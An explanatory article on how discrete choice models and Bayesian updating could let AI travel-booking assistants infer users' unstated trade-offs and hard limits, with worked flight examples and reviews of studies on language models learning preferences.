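# Inferring what users leave unsaid: choice models and AI planning assistants

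## What a request leaves out, and what a choice model estimates

An AI planning assistant plans or buys things on a user's behalf, and it often has to choose among options that all fit the request. Suppose a traveller asks one to book a flight home and gives only a date and a city. Two flights fit. Flight A costs $180 and takes 7 hours; flight B costs $260 and takes 4. The traveller did not say how much saving three hours is worth, so the assistant needs information beyond the request to decide which ticket to buy.

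Economists have worked on a version of this problem for about fifty years. Transport planners wanted to forecast how many commuters would use a new rail line. That depends on how people weigh travel time against fares, and few people can state that trade-off as a number, so the planners estimated it from what people chose. They used choice models, which are statistical models that give the probability that a person picks each option, based on the options' attributes and the person's tastes. Daniel McFadden won the Nobel prize in economics in 2000 for the theory behind them. Planners mostly apply these models to whole populations, but an assistant would have to apply them to one user, often with little evidence, and would then spend that user's money based on the result.

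### Assistants that book travel

Companies already offer this kind of delegation. At the end of September 2026, Steve Hafner and Paul English, two founders of the travel search site Kayak, launched an assistant called Lola with backing from Booking Holdings, the parent company of Booking.com. Lola proposes hotels, restaurants, events and activities with live prices, and users can compare and book them in the same chat (Motta, 2026, *Lola, i co-founder di Kayak lanciano un assistente AI*). It also asks follow-up questions and refines its suggestions during the chat (24matins, 2026, *Booking.com lance Lola, son assistant IA pour réserver vos voyages*).

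A second agent from the same group, Vayo, is closer to the flight example. Since 17 November 2026 it has booked flights as well as hotels and excursions, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *Booking.com母公司推AI訂位功能 連競爭對手商品都能代訂* (2026). Vayo connects to the user's mailbox, reads old booking confirmations and works from those. *砸億元投資 AI Agent 旅遊巨頭推信箱整合工具搶客* (2026), from the same outlet, describes the service as an invitation-only test in the United States. Glenn Fogel, the chief executive of Booking Holdings, told investors in early November that most testers were willing to let it read their whole mailbox history. As of August 2026, AI tools still produced under 1% of the room nights in the hotel booking market.

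Some sellers do not want AI agents as customers. On 11 November 2026, United Airlines announced in *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) that it would keep unauthorized personal agents off its own platforms and block them from reaching it through travel agencies. It gave security as the main reason, since travellers who hand over a login may end up with purchases or account changes they never intended. It also cited federal rules that require a human to confirm at check-in that the bags contain nothing banned. The terms require written permission for AI agents, as Southern (2026) explains in *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open*, which is a little softer than the ban reported in headlines. The aviation analyst Henry Harteveldt saw a commercial motive too. He argued in Slashdot's *United Airlines Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights On Behalf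 of Travelers* (2026) that United does not want another powerful intermediary between itself and its passengers, or the cost of a surge in automated flight searches.

*Seeking Value* (Mills, 2026) reports that Andrew Jordan, Travelport's chief technology officer, expects such restrictions to be temporary. Travelport connects airlines to booking platforms and hopes to sell to agencies whose customers shop through assistants, so it would benefit if he is right. Whether or not the restrictions last, United's worry about unintended purchases applies to every assistant that has permission to buy. An assistant can make such a purchase without any security failure, by doing exactly what the user typed.

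### Weights, limits and circumstances

The traveller in the example has left three kinds of thing unsaid, and they call for different treatment.

A choice model estimates weights on the flights' attributes, here price and hours. The weights describe a trade-off, in which a large enough advantage on one attribute makes up for a shortfall on another. If flight A, which takes 7 hours, were cheap enough, most travellers who now prefer flight B would switch to it.

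A hard limit is a condition that an option must meet, whatever its other advantages. Suppose both flights leave at noon, with no change of time zone, and the traveller has to be home by 18:00. Flight B lands at 16:00, which gives the traveller two hours to get home from the airport. Flight A lands at 19:00, so no discount would make it acceptable.

A limit often comes from a fact about the user's circumstances. For example, the traveller may have to collect a child at six. An assistant that knows this can work out when the limit no longer applies, which it couldn't do from "home by 18:00" alone. If a grandparent can collect the child, flight A becomes an option again. If the flight home falls in the school holidays, there may be no limit at all. A person's weights might carry over to some degree from one trip to the next, but a limit that comes from a child's timetable carries over only to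 trips where that timetable applies.

Missing the limit also does more harm than getting the weights slightly wrong. With slightly wrong weights, the assistant buys a ticket the traveller likes a little less than the other one, but missing the limit leaves a child waiting at school.

Real requests mix circumstances, hard limits and weights. In an undated case study of Booking.com's use of its models, OpenAI quotes a speaker from the travel company on how users' requests changed. At first people typed just "Myrtle Beach", a resort town in South Carolina, as they would into a search engine. Later they wrote things like "I want to go to a quiet beach in September with my dog." That request is much better, but still incomplete. The dog is a circumstance that creates a hard limit, because a hotel that refuses dogs is unsuitable at any price. "Quiet" is probably a weight, since some people would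 accept a livelier beach for a cheaper room. The user hasn't said how much cheaper the room would have to be, or given a budget.

Mills gives a business travel example in which a user asks to book a trip within company policy. The request says that there are limits, but not whose policy applies or what it restricts. Sometimes the missing fact is more basic, such as which city the user means. 24matins recounts a case, cited by a law firm, in which an AI concierge (not Lola) booked a non-refundable hotel in Naples, Florida, for a traveller going to Naples, Italy. Estimating how that traveller weighs price against comfort would not have helped.

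### The random utility model

Choice models deal mainly with the weights. Their usual starting point is the random utility model, which describes the value of an option to a person as the sum of two parts:

U = βx + ε

U is the option's utility, a single number for how good the option is to the person, who picks the option with the highest U. The option's attributes are x, here a price in dollars and a duration in hours. The coefficients β (beta) represent the person's tastes. There is one for each attribute, and it gives the change in utility from one more unit of that attribute. The term βx is the sum of the attributes, each multiplied by its coefficient. The last term, ε (epsilon), covers everything else that affects the choice and that the analyst does not observe, such as legroom, a dislike of one airport, or an occasional careless click.

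Because of the ε term, the model yields probabilities rather than firm predictions, even if travellers do not decide at random. A traveller may know exactly why flight B is better, but the analyst sees only some of the reasons. The traveller takes B when its total utility is higher, that is, when ε(A) − ε(B) is smaller than βx(B) − βx(A). How often that happens depends on how the ε terms vary.

The standard assumption is that each option's ε is an independent draw from an extreme value distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. Its attraction is mostly convenience. The difference between two such draws follows a logistic distribution, and the probability then has a simple formula, the logit:

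P(B) = exp(βx(B)) / [exp(βx(A)) + exp(βx(B))]

Here P(B) is the probability that the traveller chooses flight B, and exp is the exponential function. Each additional flight adds a term to the denominator, and the probabilities always add up to 1. Only differences in utility matter, so a $15 airport tax on both flights doesn't change the probabilities, because it lowers both utilities by the same amount.

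Now give the traveller some coefficients, say −0.02 per dollar and −0.6 per hour. Both are negative because people dislike paying and dislike sitting on planes. The observed part of utility for each flight is then:

Flight A: (−0.02 × 180) + (−0.6 × 7) = −3.6 − 4.2 = −7.8

Flight B: (−0.02 × 260) + (−0.6 × 4) = −5.2 − 2.4 = −7.6

Flight B, the faster one, scores 0.2 higher than Flight A, and the logit formula converts that difference into a probability of 0.55 that this traveller chooses B and 0.45 that they choose A.

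### Value of time and scale

A utility of −7.6 means nothing by itself because utility has no units, so economists convert utility to money. Shortening a flight by one hour raises this traveller's utility by 0.6. Raising the price by $30 lowers it by 0.02 × 30 = 0.6, so an hour is worth $30 to this traveller. Willingness to pay for an attribute is the money a person would give up for one more unit of it. The analyst computes it by dividing the attribute's coefficient by the price coefficient. Willingness to pay to save an hour of travelling or waiting is called the value of time. If each change of planes had a coefficient of −0.5, avoiding one would be worth 0.5 / 0.02 = $25.

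The value of time gives a quick way to compare the flights. Flight B costs $80 more but saves three hours, which are worth $90 to this traveller, so it is the better buy by $10.

If both coefficients double, to −0.04 per dollar and −1.2 per hour, the value of time is still $30 an hour (1.2 divided by 0.04), and B is still better by $10. But B's lead in utility doubles to 0.4, and the probability that the traveller chooses it rises from 0.55 to 0.60. The traveller's preferences are the same, but the scale has doubled. The scale is the factor that multiplies all of a person's logit coefficients at once, and it measures how consistently they choose.

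| Coefficient per dollar | Coefficient per hour | Value of time | Probability of choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | −0.6 | $30 an hour | 0.55 |
| −0.04 | −1.2 | $30 an hour | 0.60 |
| −0.20 | −6.0 | $30 an hour | 0.88 |
| −0.04 | −0.8 | $20 an hour | 0.31 |

The analyst has to choose a scale for U, because multiplying every part of it, including ε, by the same positive number doesn't change which option is best, so choice data cannot determine that number. Analysts usually set the variance of ε to π²/6, which makes the estimated coefficients relative to the spread of ε. All the coefficients are therefore small for a person whose choices depend heavily on things the analyst cannot see, and large for a person whose choices follow price and duration closely.

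With the original coefficients, the unobserved part of each flight's utility has a standard deviation worth about $64. A $10 advantage is small compared with that, so the choice is close to a coin toss. Doubling the coefficients halves that dollar value to about $32.

Only the ratio of two coefficients measures preferences, because the scale cancels out of it. A larger coefficient per hour doesn't by itself mean that a person minds long flights more. In the last row of the table, that coefficient is −0.8, larger in size than the −0.6 in the first row, but an hour is worth only $20 to this person, who will usually take the cheap flight.

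An assistant can use the ratio to determine which ticket is the better buy, and the scale to judge how confidently it can predict what the traveller would have picked and how much to infer from any one past booking. A small scale can mean either that the traveller is erratic or that they are choosing carefully, based on something missing from the data, such as a frequent-flyer account.

### Where the logit fits badly

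The logit is simple, but it can give the wrong probabilities when options are nearly identical. This is a problem in flight search because airlines often sell seats on the same plane under two flight numbers. Suppose flight B appears twice in the results, with the same price and times. A traveller who would have picked A should still pick A, but the second listing adds a term to the formula's denominator, and the probability of A falls from 0.45 to 0.29. This happens because the logit assumes that the unobserved parts of the options are unrelated, and for two tickets on one plane they are nearly identical. More elaborate models, such as the nested logit, avoid the error by grouping similar options together. An assistant that used the plain logit would have to remove duplicates first.

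A deeper mismatch is that the formula above treats everything as a trade-off, so it can't represent hard limits. If the price of flight A falls to $100, the probability that the traveller takes it rises to 0.80, even though it lands at 19:00. If the traveller has to collect a child at 18:00, the probability should be zero, but the logit never gives exactly zero to an option on the list. The analyst can remove flight A from the list before applying the formula, but has to learn about the limit from another source unless past choices can show it. The child does not appear in x, because a choice model includes a circumstance only if somebody has recorded it.

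### Stated and revealed preference

The coefficients have been given so far, but in practice the analyst has to estimate them. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which finds the set of coefficients that makes the whole record of observed choices most probable. A single choice is weak evidence. A traveller who values time at $30 an hour would buy flight B with probability 0.55, and one with the same price coefficient who values time at $20 an hour would buy it with probability 0.40, so buying flight B only weakly favours the higher figure.

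Observing many choices helps only if the options vary. If a traveller always chooses between the same two flights, one three hours faster and $80 more expensive, and takes the faster one 55% of the time, those choices fit a value of time of $30 an hour. They fit $28 equally well with a larger scale, and $93 with a very small one. To tell these values apart, the analyst needs to see the traveller turn down some faster flights that cost a lot more and accept some that cost a little more.

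The evidence comes in two forms. Revealed preference comes from choices with real consequences, such as tickets people paid for. Stated preference comes from what people say they would choose in hypothetical situations, typically in a survey that asks them to pick one flight from each of several invented pairs.

Revealed preference has the advantage that real money was at stake, but the analyst cannot control which options people had and often does not know what they were. For example, the booking confirmations that Vayo reads in a user's mailbox show the flight the user bought and its price. They do not normally show the flights the user turned down, which the logit needs for its denominator. An assistant could try to reconstruct those flights from old fare data, but it would still have to guess which ones the traveller looked at.

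In a survey, the researcher writes the options, knows exactly what each person saw, and can vary price and duration independently. The drawback is that respondents don't have to pay for the flight they choose. They may also choose more or less consistently on a questionnaire than at a checkout. This difference in scale can make coefficients from the two sources differ even when the preferences are the same, so a fair comparison uses ratios of coefficients.

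### Four views on how an assistant should learn the rest

An assistant has more ways to learn than a transport planner. It can talk to the user, and it may run on a language model trained on a lot of text about how people travel. People disagree about what it should mainly rely on.

One view is that the assistant should estimate the user's weights from what the user has bought before, and borrow from other people's choices while that record is short. Another is that it should ask, since the user knows about the child at the school gate, which no booking history records. A third is that a language model's general knowledge already covers most of what travellers leave unsaid, so a sensible guess will usually spare the user the questions. The last is that the assistant should show a few options and let the user pick, because people often have no settled preference between saving $80 and saving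 three hours until they see the two flights side by side.

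## The case for learning from past choices

Advocates of learning from past choices think purchases are the best evidence of taste an assistant can get. Purchases involve real money, and the record of them builds up without anyone having to answer questions. Anyone can also check an estimate based on that record, because the estimate predicts the next purchase.

One person's record of choices is short, so economists and marketing researchers have supplemented it with evidence from other people. McFadden's 1974 logit model described how a population with shared tastes chooses. Later models let tastes differ between people and used each person's choices to estimate where their tastes fall within the population.

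### Why an average is no use to an assistant

Suppose half of travellers value an hour at $15 and the other half at $60. They all have the price coefficient from the earlier example, −0.02 per dollar, so their coefficients per hour are −0.3 and −1.2. The average value of time is $37.50.

Flight B costs $80 more than flight A and saves three hours. Those hours are worth $45 to a traveller who values time at $15 an hour, so that traveller loses $35 by buying B. They are worth $180 to a traveller who values time at $60 an hour, who gains $100. An assistant that used the average of $37.50 an hour would value the three hours at $112.50 and buy B for everyone, which is the wrong ticket for half its users. More data would not help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of an average that matches no user's value of time.

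The average coefficient may be accurate enough for a transport planner who is forecasting total demand. The two types choose B with probabilities of 0.33 and 0.88, so about 61% of travellers take it, while a logit with the average coefficient predicts 66%.

Marketing researchers had a reason to study how customers differ, since a shop can use those differences to decide who gets a coupon. Greene's *Discrete Choice Modeling* quotes two of these researchers, Greg Allenby and Peter Rossi, who complained in 1999 that economists often treat differences between people as a statistical nuisance.

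### Estimating the spread of tastes

A mixed logit is a logit in which the coefficients differ between people according to an estimated distribution. Two pairs of researchers introduced it in 1980 to study demand for cars, and McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, later worked out how general it is. The analyst chooses a shape for the distribution, such as a bell curve, and estimates its mean and spread. The probability of a choice is then the ordinary logit probability, averaged over everyone's possible tastes:

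P(B) = ∫ L(B | β) g(β | θ) dβ

Here L is the logit formula for a person with coefficients β, g is the distribution of β in the population, and θ (theta) stands for the numbers that describe g, such as its mean and spread.

Nobody observes β directly, so the evidence that it varies between travellers comes mainly from repeated choices. Suppose each traveller chooses between A and B three times. If everyone had the same 61% chance of buying B, about 22% would buy it all three times and 6% would never buy it. With the two types, the figures are 36% and 15%, because the same people keep making the same choice. A mixed logit attributes such streaks to lasting differences in taste.

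The integral usually has no exact solution, so a computer approximates it. It starts from a guess at θ and draws many possible values of β from the distribution. For each draw, it multiplies the logit probabilities of one person's choices, and then it averages the products across draws. It does the same for every person, then adjusts θ until the whole record of choices is as probable as possible.

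### What the approximation result promises

McFadden and Train proved that mixed logits can approximate any random utility model under fairly mild conditions. For any tolerance, such as one percentage point, there is a mixed logit whose probabilities differ from the true ones by no more than that, for every set of options and every kind of consumer in the model's range. The conditions include that utility changes continuously with the attributes and that ties have zero probability. The proof approximates the true utility with a polynomial in the attributes, gives it random coefficients, and adds a small extreme value term, which makes the model a mixed logit.

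This is reassuring for learning from choices, because the logit formula does not by itself restrict which tastes the model can represent. But the theorem allows any function of the attributes, and a model that uses price and hours without transforming them may not be enough.

Suppose three flights differ only in when they leave, at 05:00, 10:00 and 23:00, and every traveller prefers 10:00. If departure time enters the model as a single number with one coefficient, each simulated traveller prefers either the earliest or the latest flight. The model never gives the 10:00 flight a probability above one half, whatever distribution the analyst chooses for that coefficient across the population. Adding the square of the departure time would fix this, but the analyst has to think to include it.

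McFadden and Train acknowledge that their theorem gives no practical guidance on which terms to add or how many. The theorem also guarantees only that a good approximation exists, and the data may not be enough to identify it. *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (Chang, Narita and Saito, 2022) derives the exact condition under which mixed logits and their relatives are flexible enough to approximate any random utility model. It also applies the method to real data and finds that the errors can be large if the condition fails.

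### From the population to one traveller

A distribution of tastes tells an assistant what users are like in general. To learn about one user, it can treat that distribution as a prior and update it with Bayes' rule:

h(β | y) = P(y | β) × g(β) / P(y)

The posterior, h, is the probability of the tastes β given the user's choices y. It is high for tastes that are common in the population and would have made those choices likely. Dividing by P(y), the overall probability of the choices, makes the posterior add up to 1.

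Before the first booking, the user is equally likely to be a $60 traveller or a $15 traveller. The user then buys B, which costs $80 more and saves three hours. For a $60 traveller, B's lead in utility is (1.2 × 3) − (0.02 × 80) = 2.0, so the probability of buying it is 0.88. For a $15 traveller, the lead is (0.3 × 3) − 1.6 = −0.7, and the probability is 0.33. Multiplying each probability by the prior of 0.50 gives 0.440 and 0.166, which add up to 0.606. The probability that the user is a $60 traveller is now 0.440 / 0.606 = 0.73, and this becomes the prior for the next booking.

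| Times the user has bought B | Probability of the $60 type | Expected value of an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | $37.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | $48 |
| 2 | 0.88 | $54 |
| 3 | 0.95 | $58 |

If the user then buys flight A once, the probability that they are a $60 traveller falls from 0.95 to 0.77. One purchase of the cheaper ticket is stronger evidence than one purchase of the more expensive ticket, because a $60 traveller buys A only 12% of the time, while a $15 traveller buys B a third of the time.

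How much the assistant learns also depends on the options the user could choose from. The next table keeps the prior at 0.50 and varies how the second flight compares with the first.

| Second flight, compared with the first | $15 type buys it | $60 type buys it | Probability of $60 type if bought | Probability of $60 type if refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 more, 3 hours faster | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
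| $110 more, 3 hours faster | 0.21 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| $400 more, 3 hours faster | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| $80 less, 3 hours faster | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| $80 more, same duration | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Almost everybody refuses to pay $400, and almost everybody takes a flight that is both faster and cheaper, so these usual choices hardly change the estimate. A choice between two flights of the same duration reveals nothing about the value of time. Choices are useful when saving the three hours costs between $45 and $180, because the two types of user then want different tickets. A user can therefore book dozens of flights without the assistant learning much about how they value time.

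The two-type prior also rules out any user who is neither type. Suppose the user actually values an hour at $30 and buys B 55% of the time. After 20 typical choices, the assistant would be more than 99% sure that the user values an hour at $15, which is half the true value. A continuous distribution of tastes avoids this particular error.

### Does the update improve predictions?

Revelt and Train (1999), in *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit*, tested the method on 361 households choosing an electricity supplier. Each household answered 8 to 12 hypothetical questions, with four suppliers in each. The suppliers differed in price, contract length, how well known they were, and whether the rate varied by season or time of day. Revelt and Train estimated the population's tastes and each household's tastes from every answer except each household's last, then used those estimates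 to predict the last answer.

Using only the population distribution, the model assigned an average probability of 0.35 to the supplier the household picked, compared with 0.25 for random guessing. Updating on the household's earlier answers raised the average to 0.50. The probability rose for 260 households, by an average of 0.26, and fell for the other 101, by an average of 0.12.

The individual estimates could differ from the average in sign as well as size. The average household wanted about a quarter of a cent off each kilowatt-hour for every extra year of contract, but the first household in the data would have paid nearly that much more for a longer contract, presumably to lock in its price. A supplier that relied on the average would have offered this household a discount on a longer contract when it was willing to pay extra.

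Revelt and Train suggest several reasons why the update sometimes made predictions worse. The last question may have involved a trade-off that the earlier ones did not cover, and some respondents may have answered erratically. Other households may have cared about attributes that the researchers had dropped because they made no difference in the population as a whole. An assistant's developers could easily make the same mistake, since a model that fits the average traveller well can leave out something a particular user always looks for.

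To measure how quickly the estimates improve, Revelt and Train also simulated customers whose true tastes they knew, with coefficients that had a standard deviation of 1 in the population. Without any choices from the customer, the estimate was off by 0.80 on average. One choice reduced the error only to 0.72, but it fell to about 0.45 after 10 choices, 0.35 after 20, and 0.24 after 50. Most of the improvement comes early, but it takes more than one or two choices.

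This is good evidence that a person's choices predict their later ones. It is weaker evidence for learning from purchases, because the households were answering a survey, and they answered it in one sitting, so their tastes had little time to change.

Allenby and Rossi estimate individual coefficients with a slightly different method, hierarchical Bayes. A person's choices depend on that person's coefficients, the coefficients come from a population distribution, and the analyst puts a prior on the mean and spread of that distribution. A computer alternates between drawing plausible coefficients for each person, given the current guess about the population, and drawing a plausible population, given everyone's coefficients. After many repetitions, the draws for one person approximate that person's posterior. Revelt and Train also apply Bayes' rule to individuals but estimate the population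 distribution by maximum likelihood. With either method, the estimate for someone with few recorded choices stays near the population average, and it moves away from that average as the person's record grows.

### Can language models make the same update?

An assistant built on a language model might read the user's history and make a recommendation without running a choice model. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works.

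The researchers created 624 simulated users. Each has fixed preferences about a flight's departure time, duration, number of stops and price, each rated on a five-point scale from strongly preferring low values to strongly preferring high ones. This gives 625 possible combinations, and the researchers left out the one with no preferences. In each of five rounds, the language model is given three flights and recommends one, and the user then reveals the right answer. After each round, the researchers tested the model on 100 new sets of three flights, without feedback.

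The benchmark was a program that does exact Bayesian updating. It first treats all 624 users as equally likely. After each round it eliminates every user who would have chosen differently, then recommends the flight that best fits the average preferences of the remaining users. Even this program was right only 81% of the time after five rounds, because several sets of preferences usually still fit the evidence.

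| Who recommends | Correct after round 1 | Correct after round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Human participants | 39% | 47% |
| Exact Bayesian program | 58% | 81% |

Random guessing gets 33%. Most of the language models learned little after the first round, with Llama 3 70B the clearest exception. The 720 human participants, who each played the assistant to one of 48 simulated users, improved more than most of the models did but also ended far below the benchmark.

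Gemma 2 9B did no better when the researchers prompted it to reason step by step, wrote the flights as plain numbers, or extended the session to 30 rounds. Its recommendations did not improve much even when they told it in words what the benchmark had concluded about the user, so part of the problem was using known preferences to choose the right flight. The original models generally did better when the researchers asked them only to rate the user's preferences and had a separate program pick the flight. An assistant could similarly use a language model for the conversation and ordinary software to maintain the posterior.

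### Training models to imitate the Bayesian program

Qiu and colleagues then trained the three smaller models on 6,240 five-round sessions. One version of each model learned from sessions in which the assistant always recommended the flight the user wanted. Another learned from the Bayesian program's recommendations, which were often wrong, especially in the early rounds. The table gives accuracy after the fifth round.

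| Task and model | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights, Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Flights, Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Flights, Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |
| Hotels, Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Hotels, Llama 3 8B | 41% | 56% | 65% |
| Hotels, Qwen 2.5 7B | 36% | 48% | 59% |
| Shopping, Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 61% | 73% |
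| Shopping, Llama 3 8B | 59% | 63% | 70% |
| Shopping, Qwen 2.5 7B | 43% | 66% | 69% |

A model can learn more from wrong answers than from right ones, provided the mistakes are reasonable. In the first round, nobody could know what the user wants, so a correct answer is partly luck from the model's point of view, with no rule behind it to learn. The Bayesian program's guess, even when wrong, follows from the evidence so far. When the researchers instead replaced 40% of the correct answers with random errors, the trained Gemma barely beat the untrained one.

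The models had trained only on flights. The hotel task has the same structure with different attributes, so some transfer is unsurprising. The shopping task is a harder test because it uses descriptions of real products and users who want things such as a machine-washable shirt in size XL. Bayesian training helped all three models there too, although for Qwen its lead over training on correct answers was not statistically significant.

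Finally, 500 people took the role of the user, first rating their own preferences and then choosing flights. The untrained models did well from the start but did not improve. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) describes these models as tending to assume that everyone wants the cheapest option. That assumption suited most participants, who wanted cheaper flights. A good guess about people in general helps a lot when an assistant knows nothing yet about the user, which is the main argument for relying on a language model's general knowledge.

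The models trained on the Bayesian program kept improving with human users and outperformed the program. People's choices matched their stated preferences only 60% of the time. The exact program eliminates a set of preferences after a single contrary choice, so one careless click can permanently rule out the user's true preferences. A logit handles such choices better because it gives every option some probability. The trained Gemma was also more robust than the program in simulations where users chose a flight other than their best one 10% to 60% of the time.

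### Evidence from newer models

All eight language models in the experiment are now old, and Qiu and colleagues left open whether their training method would help models that reason at length before answering. A follow-up from October 2026, *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, used the same small models. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues examined the internal states of the trained Gemma to see whether it had learned to form beliefs about the user or only to produce answers similar to the Bayesian program's. They could read estimates of the user's preferences from its middle layers, more accurately than from the version trained on correct answers. When the trained Gemma disagreed with the program, it usually leaned towards the program's second choice. Transplanting its beliefs into the version trained on correct answers improved that version's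 recommendations, but did not make them as good as those of the Bayesian-trained version.

A related task provides some evidence about a newer model. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), GPT-5 gathers clues over several rounds and then chooses one of four options. After 15 rounds, the probability of its choice given the clues was 52% without extended reasoning and 80% with it. The task involves no user or preferences, so these results can't settle how GPT-5 would do with flights, but they make it risky to assume that current reasoning models would stop learning after one round, as the 2024 models did.

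### What the method needs

Revelt and Train point out that the update works only for customers whose earlier choices the analyst has seen. For a new user, the posterior is the same as the prior, so the assistant can rely only on the population's preferences. A user who flies twice a year needs five years to make ten choices, and their value of time may have changed by then. An assistant that presents the flights itself can at least record the ones the user turns down, which old booking confirmations leave out.

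When an assistant has seen only a few of a user's choices, its estimate depends heavily on data from other people, who need to be comparable to the user. If only 10% of travellers were of the $60 type, three purchases of flight B would raise the probability that a user is of that type from 0.10 to 0.68. Starting from 0.50, the same purchases would raise it to 0.95. Both calculations are correct for their own population, but an assistant for business travellers that took its prior from holidaymakers would adapt too slowly. Analysts can reduce this problem by letting the distribution of tastes vary with known characteristics, such as whether an employer pays. Some researchers propose using a language model to supply the prior instead.

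More attributes also make the problem harder. With eight attributes instead of four, Qiu and colleagues' five-point scale allows 390,624 possible users, and five choices rule out too few of them. A real traveller may care about more than eight things, and some purchases will be mistakes or habits that give little evidence of what the traveller wants.

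## The case for asking, and the gap between what people say and do

People who want assistants to ask questions point out that some of what an assistant needs would never appear in a purchase history. If a night train opens on a route the user has always flown, no past ticket shows how they would compare a bed on the train with a seat on the plane.

Even a long record of varied flights helps little when the flights' attributes change together. Suppose every hour saved on the user's usual routes adds $25 to the fare. The earlier traveller, who values an hour at $30, gains a net 0.1 of utility from each hour saved (0.6 − 25 × 0.02). A traveller with coefficients of −0.002 per dollar and −0.15 per hour values an hour at $75, but also gains 0.1. The logit model gives both travellers the same probabilities for every flight, so an assistant cannot tell them apart from their bookings. But if an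 airline charges $50 for each hour saved, the first should refuse and the second should accept. Faster flights also tend to be direct, so a booking history may not show whether the user dislikes long journeys or changing planes.

An assistant can separate these things by asking, if the user has a preference to report. It may also learn about the child who needs to be picked up at six.

### How a stated choice experiment works

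Researchers usually collect stated preferences with a stated choice experiment. They list the attributes, pick a few levels for each, and combine the levels so that no attribute tracks another. With two levels of extra cost and two levels of time saved, there are four possible offers:

| Extra cost | Hours saved | Cost per hour saved | Values an hour at $15 | Values an hour at $30 | Values an hour at $60 |
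|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 4 | $12.50 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| $50 | 2 | $25.00 | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts |
| $130 | 4 | $32.50 | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |
| $130 | 2 | $65.00 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

A traveller who accepts the first two offers and refuses the others values an hour at between $25 and $32.50. Airlines have no reason to sell such a convenient set of tickets, but a researcher can make one up. Real answers are noisier, so researchers ask several questions and fit a logit model.

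These three travellers all respond the same way to the offers at $12.50 and $65 an hour, so those offers do not help to distinguish them. An adaptive design avoids such questions. It starts with a prior over the user's tastes. For each possible question, it calculates the posterior after each possible answer and the average uncertainty that would remain. It then selects the question with the lowest average, updates on the answer, and repeats the calculation.

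Uncertainty is usually measured in bits, and not knowing which of two equally likely cases is true is one bit. The assistant therefore starts with one bit of uncertainty about the earlier user, who is equally likely to value an hour at $15 or at $60. Offering to save them three hours for $112 would remove 0.27 bits on average. The same offer would remove 0.14 bits at $20 and only 0.004 at $400. When many values of time are possible, a user who accepts the $112 offer would next see a more expensive one, and a user who refuses would see a cheaper one.

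An assistant could do the same with real flights by choosing which two to show the user. It would need a separate calculation to decide whether even the best question is worth interrupting the user for.

### Asking in ordinary language

A choice experiment can only cover attributes that its designer thought of. Users who write in their own words can mention anything, and how they word a request is also evidence of what they want.

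Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, give the example of a traveller who asks for "the JetBlue flight" when it is also an expensive one. The choice alone suggests that the traveller may like JetBlue or may like expensive flights. The wording suggests that JetBlue is what matters. Their model assumes that people choose their words partly to identify a flight and partly to describe their tastes:

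P(words | tastes) = α × P(words | best flight) + (1 − α) × P(words | tastes in general)

The researchers set α, the weight on identifying the flight, to 0.5. They then use Bayes' rule to compute a posterior over tastes from the words.

To test this, Lin and colleagues paired online workers for 813 booking games. One player received preferences over eight flight features and described the flight they wanted, and the other tried to book it. The researchers then checked how often the model's estimate picked the right flight from new sets of three, where guessing is right 33% of the time. The estimate was right 52.8% of the time using only the flight that each request implied, 57.8% using only the wording, and 59.1% using both. For comparison, a program given three of the eight preferences exactly, and nothing about the others, would be right 60.2% of the time.

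The wording helped most at the start of a game. Players kept mentioning the same few features, whereas each new choice gave some evidence about all eight. Even players who tried to describe everything left their trade-offs unclear. One wrote that price and stops were "a bad factor", without saying how many dollars avoiding a stop was worth. The players also had an advantage over real travellers, because the researchers had told them exactly what preferences to have.

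An assistant can also ask users about their preferences. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called GATE, in which GPT-4 questions a user for five minutes and then predicts their answers to new cases. The researchers recruited 388 people and tested three topics: which articles they would read, which email addresses a website should accept, and when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. GPT-4 asked open questions, yes-or-no questions, or questions about specific examples. In 6 of 10 comparisons, its predictions were better than those based on a paragraph the user had written. Yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraph on all three topics, though the bread sample was too small to be sure of that result. People generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing the paragraph, and often less demanding.

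For email addresses, predictions were slightly worse with the written paragraphs than with no information about the user. This may have been noise, but some people had described rules they did not follow. One wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". An assistant that treated the written rule as a hard limit would have rejected an address the user was happy with.

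GPT-4 had no explicit way to calculate which question would be most informative. OPEN, a method that Kunal Handa and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds one. A language model identifies the features that might matter and puts the questions into words, while a Bayesian program decides what to ask, as in an adaptive choice experiment. In tests with users, OPEN did better than earlier methods that used only one of the two.

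### Turning a description into a utility function

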